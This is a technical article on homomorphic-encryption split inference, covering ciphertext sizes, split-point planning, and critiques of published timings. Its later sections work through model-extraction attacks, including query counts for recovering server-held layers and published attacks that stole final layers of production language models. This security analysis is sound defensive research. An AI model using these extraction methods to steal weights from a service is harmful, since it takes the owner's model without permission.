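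In this system, the payload depends on the remaining levels and not on how many numbers the activation contains, as long as they fit into the 4,096 slots of one ciphertext. The server's final answer consists of ten scores and still occupies 69 KB. The output of the first convolution, at most about 2,700 numbers, would fit into one ciphertext, as the 529-byte activation does. For an activation with more than 4,096 numbers, the client would have to send a second ciphertext, which would double the payload.

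The client sends 78 times as many bytes as the image contains in the first experiment and 40 times as many in the second. Including the reply, the totals are 339 KB and 208 KB. Both are small enough for an ordinary internet connection, so the time saved matters more here than the number of bytes.

The server's time fell by a factor of 43, and depth explains only part of that. The last layer starts from the same remaining levels in both experiments, so it probably took about 97 milliseconds each time. That leaves about four seconds in the slower experiment for the first fully connected layer and the square. Benaissa and colleagues measured only 4 to 8 milliseconds for squaring in a similar network, so the fully connected layer must have taken almost all of that time. In their network, the first fully connected layer had 256 inputs and took 1,085 milliseconds, while the second had 64 inputs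 and took 121. The first layer took nine times as long with four times as many inputs, and its larger modulus probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. A designer who wants speed should therefore try to move the widest layer near the split to the client.

In the second experiment, Hall and colleagues kept N at 8,192, although an 88-bit modulus allows N = 4,096 at the same security level. Using the smaller N would have halved both messages again. The next table extends their settings to other server parts, with sizes estimated from the size formula and the limits above. A deeper network might also need a larger scale factor.

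| Server part | Levels | Modulus | Smallest N | Ciphertext sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 1 | 88 bits | 4,096 | 66 KB |
| Two linear layers, one square | 3 | 140 bits | 8,192 | 262 KB |
| Three linear layers, two squares | 5 | 192 bits | 8,192 | 393 KB |
| Four linear layers, three squares | 7 | 244 bits | 16,384 | 1,049 KB |

The payload grows steadily until the modulus passes a limit, then jumps. Moving a layer to the client helps most when it brings the modulus back below such a limit.

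Hall and colleagues tested only two splits and report no accuracy for either. Their times for the client's own layers are too erratic to use, because the convolutions alone took 27 milliseconds, but the convolutions, a fully connected layer and a square together took 1 millisecond. Above all, they didn't run the whole network on ciphertexts, so their figures can't show how much splitting saves.

The nearest substitute is Benaissa and colleagues' fully encrypted digit-recognition network, which had one convolution, two fully connected layers and two squaring steps. It used N = 8,192, a 206-bit modulus and a total payload of 427 KB. Inference took 1.46 seconds on a cloud machine with 8 virtual processors and 0.89 seconds with 16. Accuracy was 97.4%, compared with 97.7% without encryption. This network was faster than Hall and colleagues' first split network, but the hardware and layers differ,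 so the comparison doesn't show that splitting slowed inference. Still, full encryption is a serious alternative for a network this small, and a shallow split may save too little to justify disclosing layers.

Larger networks make splitting more attractive. One of Kun's demonstrations detects credit card fraud with three linear layers and two sigmoids (smooth S-shaped functions that the compiler replaces with polynomials). It takes 2 seconds on a single processor thread, about 4,000 times longer than without encryption, and the first linear layer takes 1.2 seconds of that. A ten-layer convolutional network that recognises a spoken word takes 20 minutes. A recommendation model takes 5 minutes on one thread but reportedly only about half a second on a graphics card similar to Nvidia's H100.

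### Keys, a cost paid once

None of these payloads includes the evaluation keys, which the client sends once before its first query. Each client has its own set, and larger matrix multiplications require more keys because they use more rotations. According to Kun, the keys for the biggest HEIR demonstrations take up about 40 GiB per user. Most of that is for bootstrapping, and Kun guesses that an application without bootstrapping might need only 1 GiB. A server part with few levels never needs bootstrapping, so splitting the network reduces the total key size as well as the payload.

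Even 1 GiB of keys is as much data as about 3,000 inferences in Hall and colleagues' first experiment, so for a client with only a few queries, the keys are nearly all of the traffic. The server also has to store the keys, and a million users with 40 GiB each would fill more than 2,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes (Kun's figure of 512 is too low). If the server computes on a graphics card, it also has to load the right user's keys for each request, which Kun estimates could take hundreds of milliseconds, about as long as the computation. Encrypted inference therefore suits a service with a few regular clients better than one with millions of occasional users.

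### What repeated exchange costs

Training requires two exchanges for every small batch of examples, repeated thousands of times, so any inefficiency in the encryption becomes noticeable. In Khan and colleagues' heart-recording experiment, one pass through 19,267 recordings produced 116 terabytes of traffic with the largest encryption parameters.

*Split Ways* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023), a companion study, compared five sets of parameters on a smaller dataset of 13,245 heartbeats. The server again held one linear layer. Without encryption, a pass took 8.6 seconds and used 33 megabytes, and the trained network was 88.1% accurate.

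| N | Modulus | Scale factor | Time per pass | Traffic per pass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 200 bits | 2^40 | 14.0 hours | 37.8 TB | 85.3% |
| 8,192 | 122 bits | 2^21 | 13.6 hours | 22.4 TB | 80.6% |
| 4,096 | 100 bits | 2^20 | 5.0 hours | 4.6 TB | 80.8% |
| 4,096 | 80 bits | 2^21 | 4.2 hours | 4.5 TB | 85.4% |
| 2,048 | 54 bits | 2^16 | 1.4 hours | 0.6 TB | 22.7% |

Halving N from 8,192 to 4,096 cut the time by about two-thirds and the traffic by at least four-fifths. The best accuracy came from an 80-bit modulus, so a designer gains nothing by choosing parameters larger than the depth requires. Parameters can also be too small. In the last row, a scale factor of 2^16 made the numbers too coarse, and the network did little better than guessing among five classes. The same setting had worked on the larger collection, where the network reached 65.3%, so precision needs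 testing on each task.

Encryption alone doesn't explain this much traffic. The first row shows almost 3 gigabytes per heartbeat, but a heartbeat's activation has only 256 numbers, and a single ciphertext of a few hundred kilobytes can hold 16 such activations. Most of the traffic must come from inefficient packing or from sending the same data repeatedly. Careless set-ups can produce this much traffic, so the figures are a poor guide to how much encrypted inference needs.

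Training also opened a leak that inference doesn't have. To let the server update its weights without using more levels, the client sends it two sets of corrections in the clear: one for the layer's outputs and one for its weights. For a single example, each weight's correction is the output's correction multiplied by one number from the activation:

correction for weight (i, j) = activation i × correction for output j.

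The server can divide one by the other to recover the activation the client encrypted. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this step leaks activations. With batches of four examples and five classes, as here, the server has enough equations to separate the examples in most cases.

*CURE* (Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues) avoids this leak by encrypting the corrections and the server's weights under the client's key. The server learns neither, which suits a client that owns the model and only rents storage and computing power. *CURE* also reverses the usual order, so the server runs the first layers and the client runs the last. On the same heart recordings, using six processor cores, a pass took 5.3 hours with one encrypted layer and 18.9 hours with all of them, compared with 20.2 hours for Khan and colleagues' system. The designs differ too much to attribute the gain to any one change.

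Their measurements also show that handing work to the server can slow the client down. With LeNet, a small image network, the client needed 23 seconds to do all the training work itself. When the server took over the first two layers, the client needed 37 seconds, because it had to decrypt and re-encrypt a wide activation. When the server took over the first three, the activation at the split was narrower and the client needed 15 seconds.

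## Choosing the split point for time and traffic

The split point affects the server's computing time, the model's secrecy, and how many numbers the client has to encrypt and send. A designer can estimate these effects at every layer boundary and pick the fastest split that the model's owner will accept. Engineers already plan unencrypted splits this way. Cunningham traces the method to Neurosurgeon, a system that modelled the time and energy each layer needs on a device and in the cloud, then searched for the best split. For encrypted training, Kanpak and colleagues built an "advisor" that weighs the desired training time against multiplicative depth, bootstrapping and bandwidth. Li, Zhang and Au did the same for inference and published enough figures for a reader to check the result.

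### Adding up the time

Li, Zhang and Au divide the server part between two machines. An "edge" server close to the client runs the first encrypted layers, and a more powerful cloud server runs the rest. Their planner therefore chooses two boundaries: q, where the client stops, and e, where the edge server stops. The time per image is

T(q, e) is the total time needed to run the client's layers, encrypt the activations, upload them, run the edge server's layers, transfer the output to the cloud, run the cloud's layers, and return the answer.

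| Term | How the planner estimates it |
|---|---|
| Client's layers | Arithmetic operations in layers 1 to q, divided by the device's speed |
| Encryption | 0.639 seconds per ciphertext |
| Each transfer | Number of ciphertexts × size of one, divided by the bandwidth |
| Edge server's layers | 116 seconds per billion operations (256 in fully connected layers) |
| Cloud's layers | 40.5 seconds per billion operations (35.7 in fully connected layers) |

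Li, Zhang and Au timed some layers on ciphertexts and used the resulting rates to estimate the time for the other encrypted layers. For one block left out of the calibration, they estimated 112 seconds and measured 118.

The planner tries every pair of boundaries and keeps the fastest one that satisfies

weights in layers 1 to q ≤ W_max × all weights in the network.

The model's owner sets W_max, which was 0.3% in the experiments. The cap treats all weights as equally revealing, which they may not be.

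For the size of a ciphertext, the planner uses a version of the earlier size formula, in which D is the depth and b the number of bits per level:

C = 2 × N × ⌈(D + 1) × b / 64⌉ × 8 bytes.

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of 64-bit (eight-byte) words. For N = 32,768, D = 7 and b = 50, each coefficient has 400 bits and needs seven words, so C = 2 × 32,768 × 7 × 8 = 3,670,016 bytes, or 3.67 MB. A library that stores each of the eight remainders in its own word would need 4.19 MB. The planner keeps D at 7 for every split, so it doesn't account for the smaller ciphertexts that a deeper split makes possible.

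### The VGG16 experiment

The network was a variant of VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three fully connected layers. Li, Zhang and Au replaced ReLU with a quadratic function and max pooling with average pooling. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images in nine classes, and enlarged every image to 224 × 224 pixels. The client was a Raspberry Pi 4B, a single-board computer. The edge and cloud servers were containers on one 96-core machine, with 14 cores for the edge and 56 for the cloud. They calculated the communication times from assumed link speeds.

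The planner assigned Blocks I and II to the client, a single convolution to the edge server, and everything else to the cloud. The CIFAR-10 results, in seconds per image, were as follows.

| Step | Split network | Whole network in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Client's layers | 0.7 | – |
| Encryption | 16.6 | 5.9 |
| Edge server's layers | 214.5 | – |
| Cloud's layers | 800.3 | 13,350.9 (estimated) |
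| Communication (calculated) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Decryption | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,033 | 13,357 |

PathMNIST took 1,023 seconds per image. Accuracy was 88.53% on CIFAR-10 and 91.43% on PathMNIST, compared with 93.40% and 94.62% for the ordinary VGG16. The modified network also scores 88.53% on CIFAR-10 without encryption, so the loss comes from the quadratics and the changed pooling. Li, Zhang and Au say they averaged ten runs of 1,000 images each. At 1,033 seconds per image, that would take about 120 days per dataset, so it is doubtful that all those images went through the encrypted system.

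The 1,033 seconds per image is a measure of throughput, about 3.5 images per hour, and a client would wait much longer for an answer. Li, Zhang and Au processed 224 images together, in 56 batches of four with one processor thread per batch, and divided the total time of 64 hours by 224. The cloud worked on all the batches in parallel for almost 50 of those hours, so no client could have had an answer in less time than that. A single batch with the machine to itself could use more threads and finish sooner.

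The ciphertexts also have too few levels, with only seven. From the edge server's convolution onwards, the network has twelve linear layers with eleven quadratics between them, which takes at least 2 × 11 + 1 = 23 levels. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for encrypted image networks, runs VGG-16 by bootstrapping at chosen points. But bootstrapping also uses levels, and *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) budgets 15 for each bootstrap, more than these ciphertexts have in total.

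The client could instead decrypt and re-encrypt the numbers along the way. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) does this in a 12-block transformer, the type of network behind current language models. There, 13 levels are enough because they only have to last until the client next re-encrypts the numbers. Li, Zhang and Au, however, describe their inference as non-interactive. Running the stages separately on fresh ciphertexts would explain their times, but then a working system would need additional steps that the 1,033 seconds leave out.

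The measurements also imply that the edge server slows the system down. The planner had to give it at least one stage and gave it only one, a convolution that the cloud could run in about 75 seconds instead of 215. At the measured rates, a direct split between client and cloud would take about 887 seconds per image.

Second, the Raspberry Pi is fast enough to run the entire network itself. It ran 9.4 billion operations in 0.66 seconds, and at that speed it would finish the network in about two seconds, far less time than it takes to encrypt the activation. The only reason to use a server here is to keep the other weights secret.

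### When a split increases the traffic

The split also increased the payload. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while the activation after Block II has 401,408. Four images share the 16,384 slots in each ciphertext, so each image gets 4,096. A batch of four raw images fills 37 ciphertexts, or 9.25 per image, while their activations fill 104, or 26 per image.

| Traffic per image | Split network | Whole network in the cloud |
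|---|---|---|
| Client's upload | 95.4 MB | 33.9 MB |
| Edge server to cloud | 179.8 MB | – |
| Answer | 0.9 MB | 0.9 MB |
| Total | 276.2 MB | 34.9 MB |

The client's upload nearly triples, and the rest of the increase is traffic between the two servers. That traffic is large because the edge server stops after a convolution that doubles the number of channels, before the pooling step that shrinks them. The figure is somewhat too high because the planner counts every ciphertext at its full size, even after multiplications have used up some of its levels.

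In the digit network of Hall and colleagues, a deeper split halved the upload. Both results follow from the same product:

upload = number of ciphertexts × size of each.

A deeper split never makes the ciphertexts larger, but a wider activation can require more of them. The digit network needed only one ciphertext at both splits, so only the levels mattered. The activation in VGG16 was 2.7 times as wide as the image, and the planner kept the levels fixed.

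In image networks, activations typically grow before they shrink. *CryptDough* (2026), which describes a system for computing on secret data, lists 3.2 million values after VGG16's first convolution, 21 times as many as the image contains. Splitting the network there would require 196 ciphertexts per image, or 719 MB. The activation becomes smaller than the image only after Block IV.

The problem hardly arises with small images. In *End-to-End NTT on FPGA for FHE Acceleration* (2026), VGG16 on CIFAR-10 needs two ciphertexts for the first two convolutional layers and one from then on. Li, Zhang and Au enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 49 times as many pixels. At the original size, the activation after Block II would have 8,192 numbers and fit into one ciphertext.

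The extra traffic matters little here, though it would matter more with a faster server. At 10 megabits per second, the upload takes 76 seconds out of more than 1,100, and the planner chose the same split at all nine combinations of bandwidth that Li, Zhang and Au tried.

Running Blocks I and II on the client saves the cloud 381 seconds per image at the measured rate, but adds 11 seconds of encryption on the client and, at 20 megabits per second, 25 seconds of upload. Encrypting the raw image would therefore take less time than this split if the cloud were more than about eleven times faster. Graphics cards can provide a speedup of that size, as with Kun's recommendation model. On such hardware, a shallow split of a network for large images could make the client wait longer while also giving it some of the owner's weights.

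### Testing the claimed speedup

Li, Zhang and Au report that their split is 12.9 times faster than running the whole network in the cloud. They measured the computing times for the split, but they estimated the 13,351 seconds for the full network by adding up the costs of its stages. Their own operation counts and cloud rates give a very different sum. The five convolutional blocks need 30.69 billion operations and the fully connected layers 0.24 billion, so the cloud should take

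30.69 × 40.45 + 0.24 × 35.68 ≈ 1,250 seconds.

With encryption and communication included, the total time is about 1,256 seconds, and the speedup falls from 12.9 to 1.2. A small speedup is expected because the client does 30% of the operations. If every operation takes the same time, the server's work can shrink by at most a factor of 1.4, and the slow edge server reduces that gain.

The published baseline can be right only if the first two blocks take about 12,480 seconds, 33 times as long as they would at the later blocks' rate. Some increase is plausible, because early activations fill many ciphertexts and the time for squaring and pooling grows with their number. Memory may also run short. In Block I, the activations of one batch take up 784 ciphertexts, or 2.9 GB. A single copy for all 56 batches would need 161 GB of the cloud's 448 GB, and a convolution needs room for its input, its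 output and rotated copies. If the batches had to take turns, the time per image would rise. The published figures don't show that these effects add up to a factor of 33.

Another comparison in the same study points to inconsistent timings. Li, Zhang and Au also tested a variant that cuts only between complete blocks. In that variant, the cloud took 1,247 seconds per image to run Blocks IV and V and the fully connected layers. In the main experiment, it took 800 seconds to run the same layers plus two more convolutions, supposedly with the same model, machine and encryption settings. The variant's cloud and edge times are both about 2.5 times what the cost model predicts. Perhaps Li, Zhang and Au timed the variant with an older, slower version of their code. If they used that version for the full-cloud baseline too, that would explain a factor of 2.5 out of nearly 11.

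The claimed 3.9-fold advantage over this variant is therefore also doubtful, and should be about 1.5-fold according to the cost model. Without a breakdown of the baseline by stage, the best-supported gain over full encryption is 1.2-fold, or 1.4-fold without the edge server.

Implementation quality can matter far more than that. *PRICE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called NeuJeans that runs ResNet-50, a smaller network for photographs of similar size, entirely on ciphertexts in 56 seconds. The hardware and networks differ, but the fully encrypted network is 18 times faster than the split one, which is a reason to optimise the encrypted layers before giving any away.

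### What the cap costs

Because the client computes so quickly, the cap on weights largely determines the time. The next table gives estimated times per image for other split points, using the rates and activation sizes of Li, Zhang and Au, with no edge server and a one-gigabit-per-second link. Like the 1,033 seconds, these times exclude any refreshing of ciphertexts.

| Last part the client runs | Share of weights | Share of computation | Upload | Time |
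|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 34 MB | 1,256 s |
| Block I | 0.03% | 13% | 180 MB | 1,127 s |
| Block II | 0.19% | 30% | 95 MB | 887 s |
| Block III | 1.3% | 60% | 45 MB | 505 s |
| Block IV | 5.7% | 90% | 23 MB | 127 s |
| Block V | 11% | 99% | 6 MB | 12 s |
| First fully connected layer | 87% | 99.9% | 1 MB | 4 s |

If the owner caps the share of weights given away at 0.3%, they cannot halve either the time or the traffic. A cap of 6% would make the system about ten times faster than full encryption, and a cap of 11% about a hundred times faster. The owner should therefore look at the whole curve before choosing a cap. Moving the split from Block IV to Block V gives away another 5% of the weights and cuts the time by a factor of ten. Moving it one layer further saves eight seconds but gives away three-quarters of the network.

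Systems with deeper splits confirm that the last few encrypted layers take disproportionately little time to run. Li, He and colleagues tested ResNet-20, an image network with nine blocks, on CIFAR-10. An earlier system with the same processor model and number of threads took 426.5 seconds to run the whole network on ciphertexts.

| Encrypted blocks | Time | Weights the server keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
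| 9 (earlier system) | 426.5 s | 278,300 | 91.67% |
| 3 | 135.1 s | 206,300 | 92.58% |
| 1 | 16.9 s | 74,600 | 88.19% |

Cutting the server's blocks from nine to three reduced the time roughly in proportion. Cutting them from three to one made inference eight times faster, because the shorter computation also made it possible to halve N from 65,536 to 32,768. Accuracy fell in the last step, independently of encryption, because the client's part of this design is a fixed public network and only the server's single block could adapt to the task.

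Traffic barely changed, at 11.5 MB with three encrypted blocks and 10.5 MB with one, because every block's output fits into one ciphertext. Empty slots take up as much space as full ones, so the difference can't come from the number of slots in use, which is how Li, He and colleagues explain it. They calculated both figures for the smaller N, but the three-block version ran with the larger N, so its real payload may be higher.

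Pereteanu and colleagues found a similarly steep curve. Reducing the number of encrypted layers at the end of their network from four to one cut the upload before those layers from 1.1 to 0.1 MB and the total time from 28.6 to 1.1 seconds.

Nguyen and colleagues split the network as late as possible, encrypting only the final linear layer. An Nvidia Jetson, a trusted machine inside the user's organisation, runs all the earlier layers. Classifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 57 milliseconds, divided almost equally between the Jetson, data transfer and the cloud. With N = 8,192 and a depth of one, the upload is 263 KB. Accuracy is 96.64% with or without encryption, because every ReLU is computed exactly.

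They also show how much packing can change the time and data a given split needs. With a standard packing method, the same layer took 419 milliseconds in the cloud and needed 402 MB of keys and other setup data. With their own method, it took 18 milliseconds and needed 7 MB. A planner that assumes fixed time and data per operation will therefore give wrong answers once someone improves the packing.

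The drawback of this split is that the server keeps only about 5,000 weights for a ten-class task. A client could work them out from the answers, as in the two-number example.

### Why convolutional networks suit early splits and transformers don't

In VGG16, Blocks I and II account for 30% of the computation but only 0.194% of the weights, because a convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Block I uses each weight in 50,176 multiplications per image, one for each position, while a fully connected layer uses each weight once. VGG16's three fully connected layers hold 89% of its weights and do less than 1% of the computation. An owner can therefore hand over much of the computation by sharing a small, heavily used fraction of the weights.

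VGG16 is an extreme case because one fully connected layer holds 77% of its weights. Blocks I and II hold 1.8% of the convolutional weights alone. ResNet-20 has no such layer, and its first six blocks, two-thirds of the total, hold 26% of the weights. The client still gets a larger share of the computation than of the weights, but the difference is much smaller than in VGG16.

Transformers don't offer this advantage. *AEGIS* (2026) describes each block as having an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part. Both consist mainly of large linear layers. All blocks normally have the same dimensions, and each uses all its weights once per token. A client that runs k of L blocks therefore holds k/L of the blocks' weights and does k/L of their computation, so taking 30% of this work off the server would mean giving the client 30% of the weights. In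 a model with 32 blocks, each block holds about 3% of these weights, so a cap of 0.3% would not allow the client even one block.

Over most of the network, the upload doesn't shrink with depth either. If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, a 36-token prompt produces 147,456 numbers at every block boundary, which fill nine ciphertexts of 16,384 slots. The ciphertexts themselves get smaller only when the split is close to the end, because the number of levels depends on the longest stretch between two refreshes and not on how many blocks remain.

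Handing over a block still saves a lot of time in absolute terms. According to *AEGIS*, one linear layer of the language model BERT takes 270 seconds for 128 tokens, even after the server has prepared the weights in advance. But the saving is proportional to the weights disclosed, so an early split saves no more time per weight than a later one.

A split just before the last layer can work if only that layer needs to stay secret. Nguyen and colleagues split a vision transformer there, so the client ran all the transformer blocks. The model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and took 185 milliseconds per image with this split.

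## Working out what the client can learn about the model

If a server keeps only the model's last layer, every answer it returns still reveals something about that layer's weights. How much a client can learn depends on the number and type of layers kept on the server and on what the client already has.

### What the client starts with

The client has the exact weights of its own part of the network. It also knows how many numbers to encrypt, how many scores the server returns, and which encryption parameters and keys the server requires. The parameters are a clue to the depth of the server's part, and the list of rotation keys is a clue to the size of its layers.

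The client has to get everything else from queries, and split inference gives it unusual freedom in choosing them. An attacker on an ordinary cloud service controls only the raw input, and can influence the later layers only through the earlier ones. In split inference, the client sends the server an encrypted activation. The server can't read the activation, so it can't check that it came from a real x-ray. The client could send a single 1 followed by zeros, or numbers far larger than any image would produce. A semi-honest client wouldn't do this, but the encryption doesn't prevent it. The client also has less to steal. Li, Rakin and colleagues point out in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) that an attacker who already holds the client part needs only the server part to have the whole model.

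### Counting the queries for an exact copy

The counts that follow come from algebra, not from experiments. If the server part is a single linear layer, each score has the form

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

with n + 1 unknowns. Every reply gives one equation for each score, so n + 1 queries determine the whole layer, however many scores it produces. The client can send all zeros to learn b, then a 1 in each position in turn, as in the two-number example. With 64 inputs, this takes 65 queries. Ordinary inputs also work if their activations differ enough for the equations to have a single solution, so a semi-honest client can do the same with answers it has kept.

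Each squaring in the server part doubles the degree of the polynomial that the server computes. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has at most C(n + d, d) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two variables and degree 2, there are six: a constant and the coefficients of h₁, h₂, h₁², h₁h₂ and h₂². An attacker who knows nothing else about the polynomial needs one query per coefficient.

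| Server part | Inputs | Degree | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| Two linear layers, one square | 256 | 2 | 33,153 |
| Three linear layers, two squares | 256 | 4 | about 186 million |

To apply this to the digit network of Hall and colleagues, we need its layer widths, which they don't state but which we can infer from their file sizes. An unencrypted file takes four bytes per number plus about 400 bytes of overhead, so the sizes imply 512 numbers after the second convolution and 32 after the first fully connected layer. A network in OpenMined's *Differentially Private Deep Learning in 20 lines of code* has these widths, and its first convolution also matches the corresponding file size.

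In their second experiment, the server keeps one linear layer with 32 inputs, so a client can recover it with 33 queries. At 97 milliseconds each, these take about three seconds of the server's time. Nguyen and colleagues' ten-class system, which also encrypts only the final layer, would take roughly 500 queries, or half a minute.

In the first experiment, the server keeps two linear layers with a square between them. By the formula, a client would need 131,841 queries, or more than six days of the server's time. But a client that uses the structure of the network needs far fewer. Each score has the form

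f(h) = Σⱼ cⱼ (wⱼ·h + bⱼ)² + c₀

where j runs over the 32 numbers that the server squares, and wⱼ·h is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the activation. For any two activations u and v,

f(u + v) − f(u) − f(v) + f(0) = 2 Σⱼ cⱼ (wⱼ·u)(wⱼ·v).

Suppose the client keeps v fixed and sets u to 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, for each of the 512 positions in turn. For each of the ten scores, the results form a different mixture of the 32 weight lists wⱼ. Four choices of v give 40 mixtures, enough to determine the 32-dimensional space that contains all the weight lists. This takes 1 + 512 + 4 + (4 × 512) = 2,565 queries. The scores depend on the activation only through its 32 coordinates in that space, so the client can finish with another 561 queries, from the general formula with n = 32 and d = 2. The total is 3,126 queries, which take 3.6 hours of the server's time.

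Rounding errors make these attacks harder in practice, but the client can reduce their effect by sending larger activations, which makes the errors relatively smaller, and by repeating a query and averaging the replies.

The general formula soon becomes useless to an attacker as the server part gets deeper. In the VGG16 system of Li, Zhang and Au, where the client runs two blocks, the server computes a polynomial of degree 2,048 in 401,408 variables. The number of coefficients in this polynomial has more than 5,000 digits. This doesn't prove that the weights are safe, because far fewer weights determine all those coefficients, and a client might find a way to exploit that.

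### Weights that researchers have recovered

Final layers also leak in commercial services, where the attacker controls only the prompt. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) attacked the layer that turns a language model's last activation into one score per token of the vocabulary. The activation has h numbers, far fewer than the vocabulary has tokens, so the score lists from different prompts are all weighted sums of the same h lists. An attacker who collects slightly more than h score lists can find h by counting how many are linearly independent. Factorising the table of scores then gives the layer's weight matrix W, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

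The services that Carlini, Paleka and colleagues attacked returned probabilities for only a few tokens at a time, but users could raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the full lists. They recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The unknown matrix remains because the attacker never sees the activations. In split inference, a client that runs everything below the last layer computes those activations itself, so it could recover W exactly.

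Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered entire networks with ReLU activations, one layer at a time. Near a typical input, such a network behaves like a single weighted sum, because each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. For a small step δ, the expression

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

is then zero. It stops being zero at inputs where some neuron is just switching on or off. At such a point, a step along input i gives |aᵢ| × c × δ, where aᵢ is the neuron's weight for that input and c is the neuron's effect on the output. Dividing the results for two inputs cancels c and leaves the ratio of two weights. A step along both inputs at once shows whether the weights have the same sign. The neuron's overall scale doesn't matter, because doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves every answer unchanged.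 Once the attacker has the first layer, they can account for its effect and repeat the method on the next.

This attack recovered a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer and 100,480 weights in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25. A network with two hidden layers and 4,020 weights took about 370,000 queries. The attacker had to know the architecture, be able to submit any input, and see the network's unrounded scores, computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

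Later work has relaxed several of these conditions:

- **Depth.** The original method needed exponential time to find some of the signs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), found the signs much faster in a network of 1.2 million weights, but they assumed that the attacker already knew the weights' absolute values. According to Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, complete attacks still failed beyond the third layer. Their own attack recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, though each layer had only eight neurons. The copies were accurate to within 0.04% on 73% of the input space.
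- **Unknown architecture.** Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, worked out the layer types, filter sizes and pooling of every convolutional network they tested. The pattern of zeros in the recovered weights reveals which patch of the image each neuron uses.
- **Labels instead of scores.** *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes copies made from predicted labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies agreed with them on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Those inputs were noise, not images.
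- **Lower precision.** Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, used all of a network's scores where earlier attacks had used one. This made the recovered weights more accurate without extra queries, particularly in 32-bit arithmetic.

Encrypted split inference meets two of the original conditions, since the client chooses the activation it sends and receives all the scores. The condition that the network uses ReLU usually fails, because a CKKS server has to replace ReLU with a polynomial. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, extended the attack to smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, that are almost straight outside a narrow region. Their method doesn't apply to a squaring activation either, because the square function doesn't flatten into a straight line anywhere.

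The algebra above is enough for a network with one square, so the client doesn't need these attacks there. None of these studies demonstrates exact recovery for a network with several squares and layers of realistic width, but that is weak reassurance because nobody designs neural networks to resist such attacks. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov note that research on secure inference often assumes that answers reveal little about the model.

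### Copies that are good enough

An approximate copy of a model is usually enough for a thief. Li, Rakin and colleagues studied this kind of copying in split training, where several clients hold the first layers and the server sends back corrections but withholds its predictions. The target network, an eleven-layer VGG-11, started from a pretrained model and reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In one attack, the client has no data of its own. It starts with random images and uses 100,000 corrections from the server to adjust them until the server part assigns them to chosen classes with high confidence. It then trains replacement layers on these images. In another attack, the client trains the replacement layers on 1,000 of the 50,000 training images without contacting the server. For comparison, Li, Rakin and colleagues trained a complete network on the same 1,000 images without using the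 client part.

| Layers on the server | Copy from corrections, no data | Copy from 1,000 images | Same images, no client part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.6% | 92.1% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| 8 | 35.5% | 70.3% | 49.6% |

The copy made from 1,000 images is the more worrying result for encrypted split inference because making it requires no queries, so neither encryption nor a query limit would prevent it. With five layers on the server, access to the client's part of the network raised the copy's accuracy from 50% to 91%. The copy also gave the same answer as the original on 95% of test images.

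Networks for harder tasks were more difficult to copy. With five layers on the server, the copy of a CIFAR-100 (100-class) network was over 20 percentage points less accurate than the original. ResNet-20 was also harder to copy than VGG-11.

The server can't withhold predictions during inference, because the client needs them. Li, Rakin and colleagues found that existing attacks were very successful when clients could see predictions. A client with similar images could copy VGG-11 well even when the server held many layers. A client with no images needed about two million queries to copy five layers held by the server.

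Slow encryption makes that many queries impractical for now. Two million queries at 4.17 seconds each, as in Hall and colleagues' first experiment, would take 96 days of server time. At 97 milliseconds each, they would take just over two days, so this protection disappears as encrypted inference gets faster.

Hall and colleagues' own design has also failed such a test. Pereteanu and colleagues report copying it with 98% fidelity, although digits are so easy to classify that even separately trained networks agree on most of them.

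Li, Rakin and colleagues considered it impractical to leave many more layers on the server, because the server can reconstruct the clients' images when the clients run only a few layers. Encrypting the activations prevents this, so the model's owner can keep as many layers as the server can compute in the time available.

### Which layers to hide

A similar problem arises when an app runs a private model on a phone or other device. A secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area that the device's owner can't read, can hide the weights but computes slowly. Developers have therefore proposed hiding only part of the network in the enclave. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five such schemes.

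The attacker copies the exposed weights, takes the missing ones from a public model of the same design, and trains the combined model on labels obtained by querying the hidden network. The number of queries is less than 1% of the number of training images. The table shows the copies' accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| What the enclave hides | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6% | 81.6% | 72.8% |
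| The last layer | 41.6% | 70.1% | 63.7% |
| The first four layers | 46.5% | 78.0% | 72.2% |
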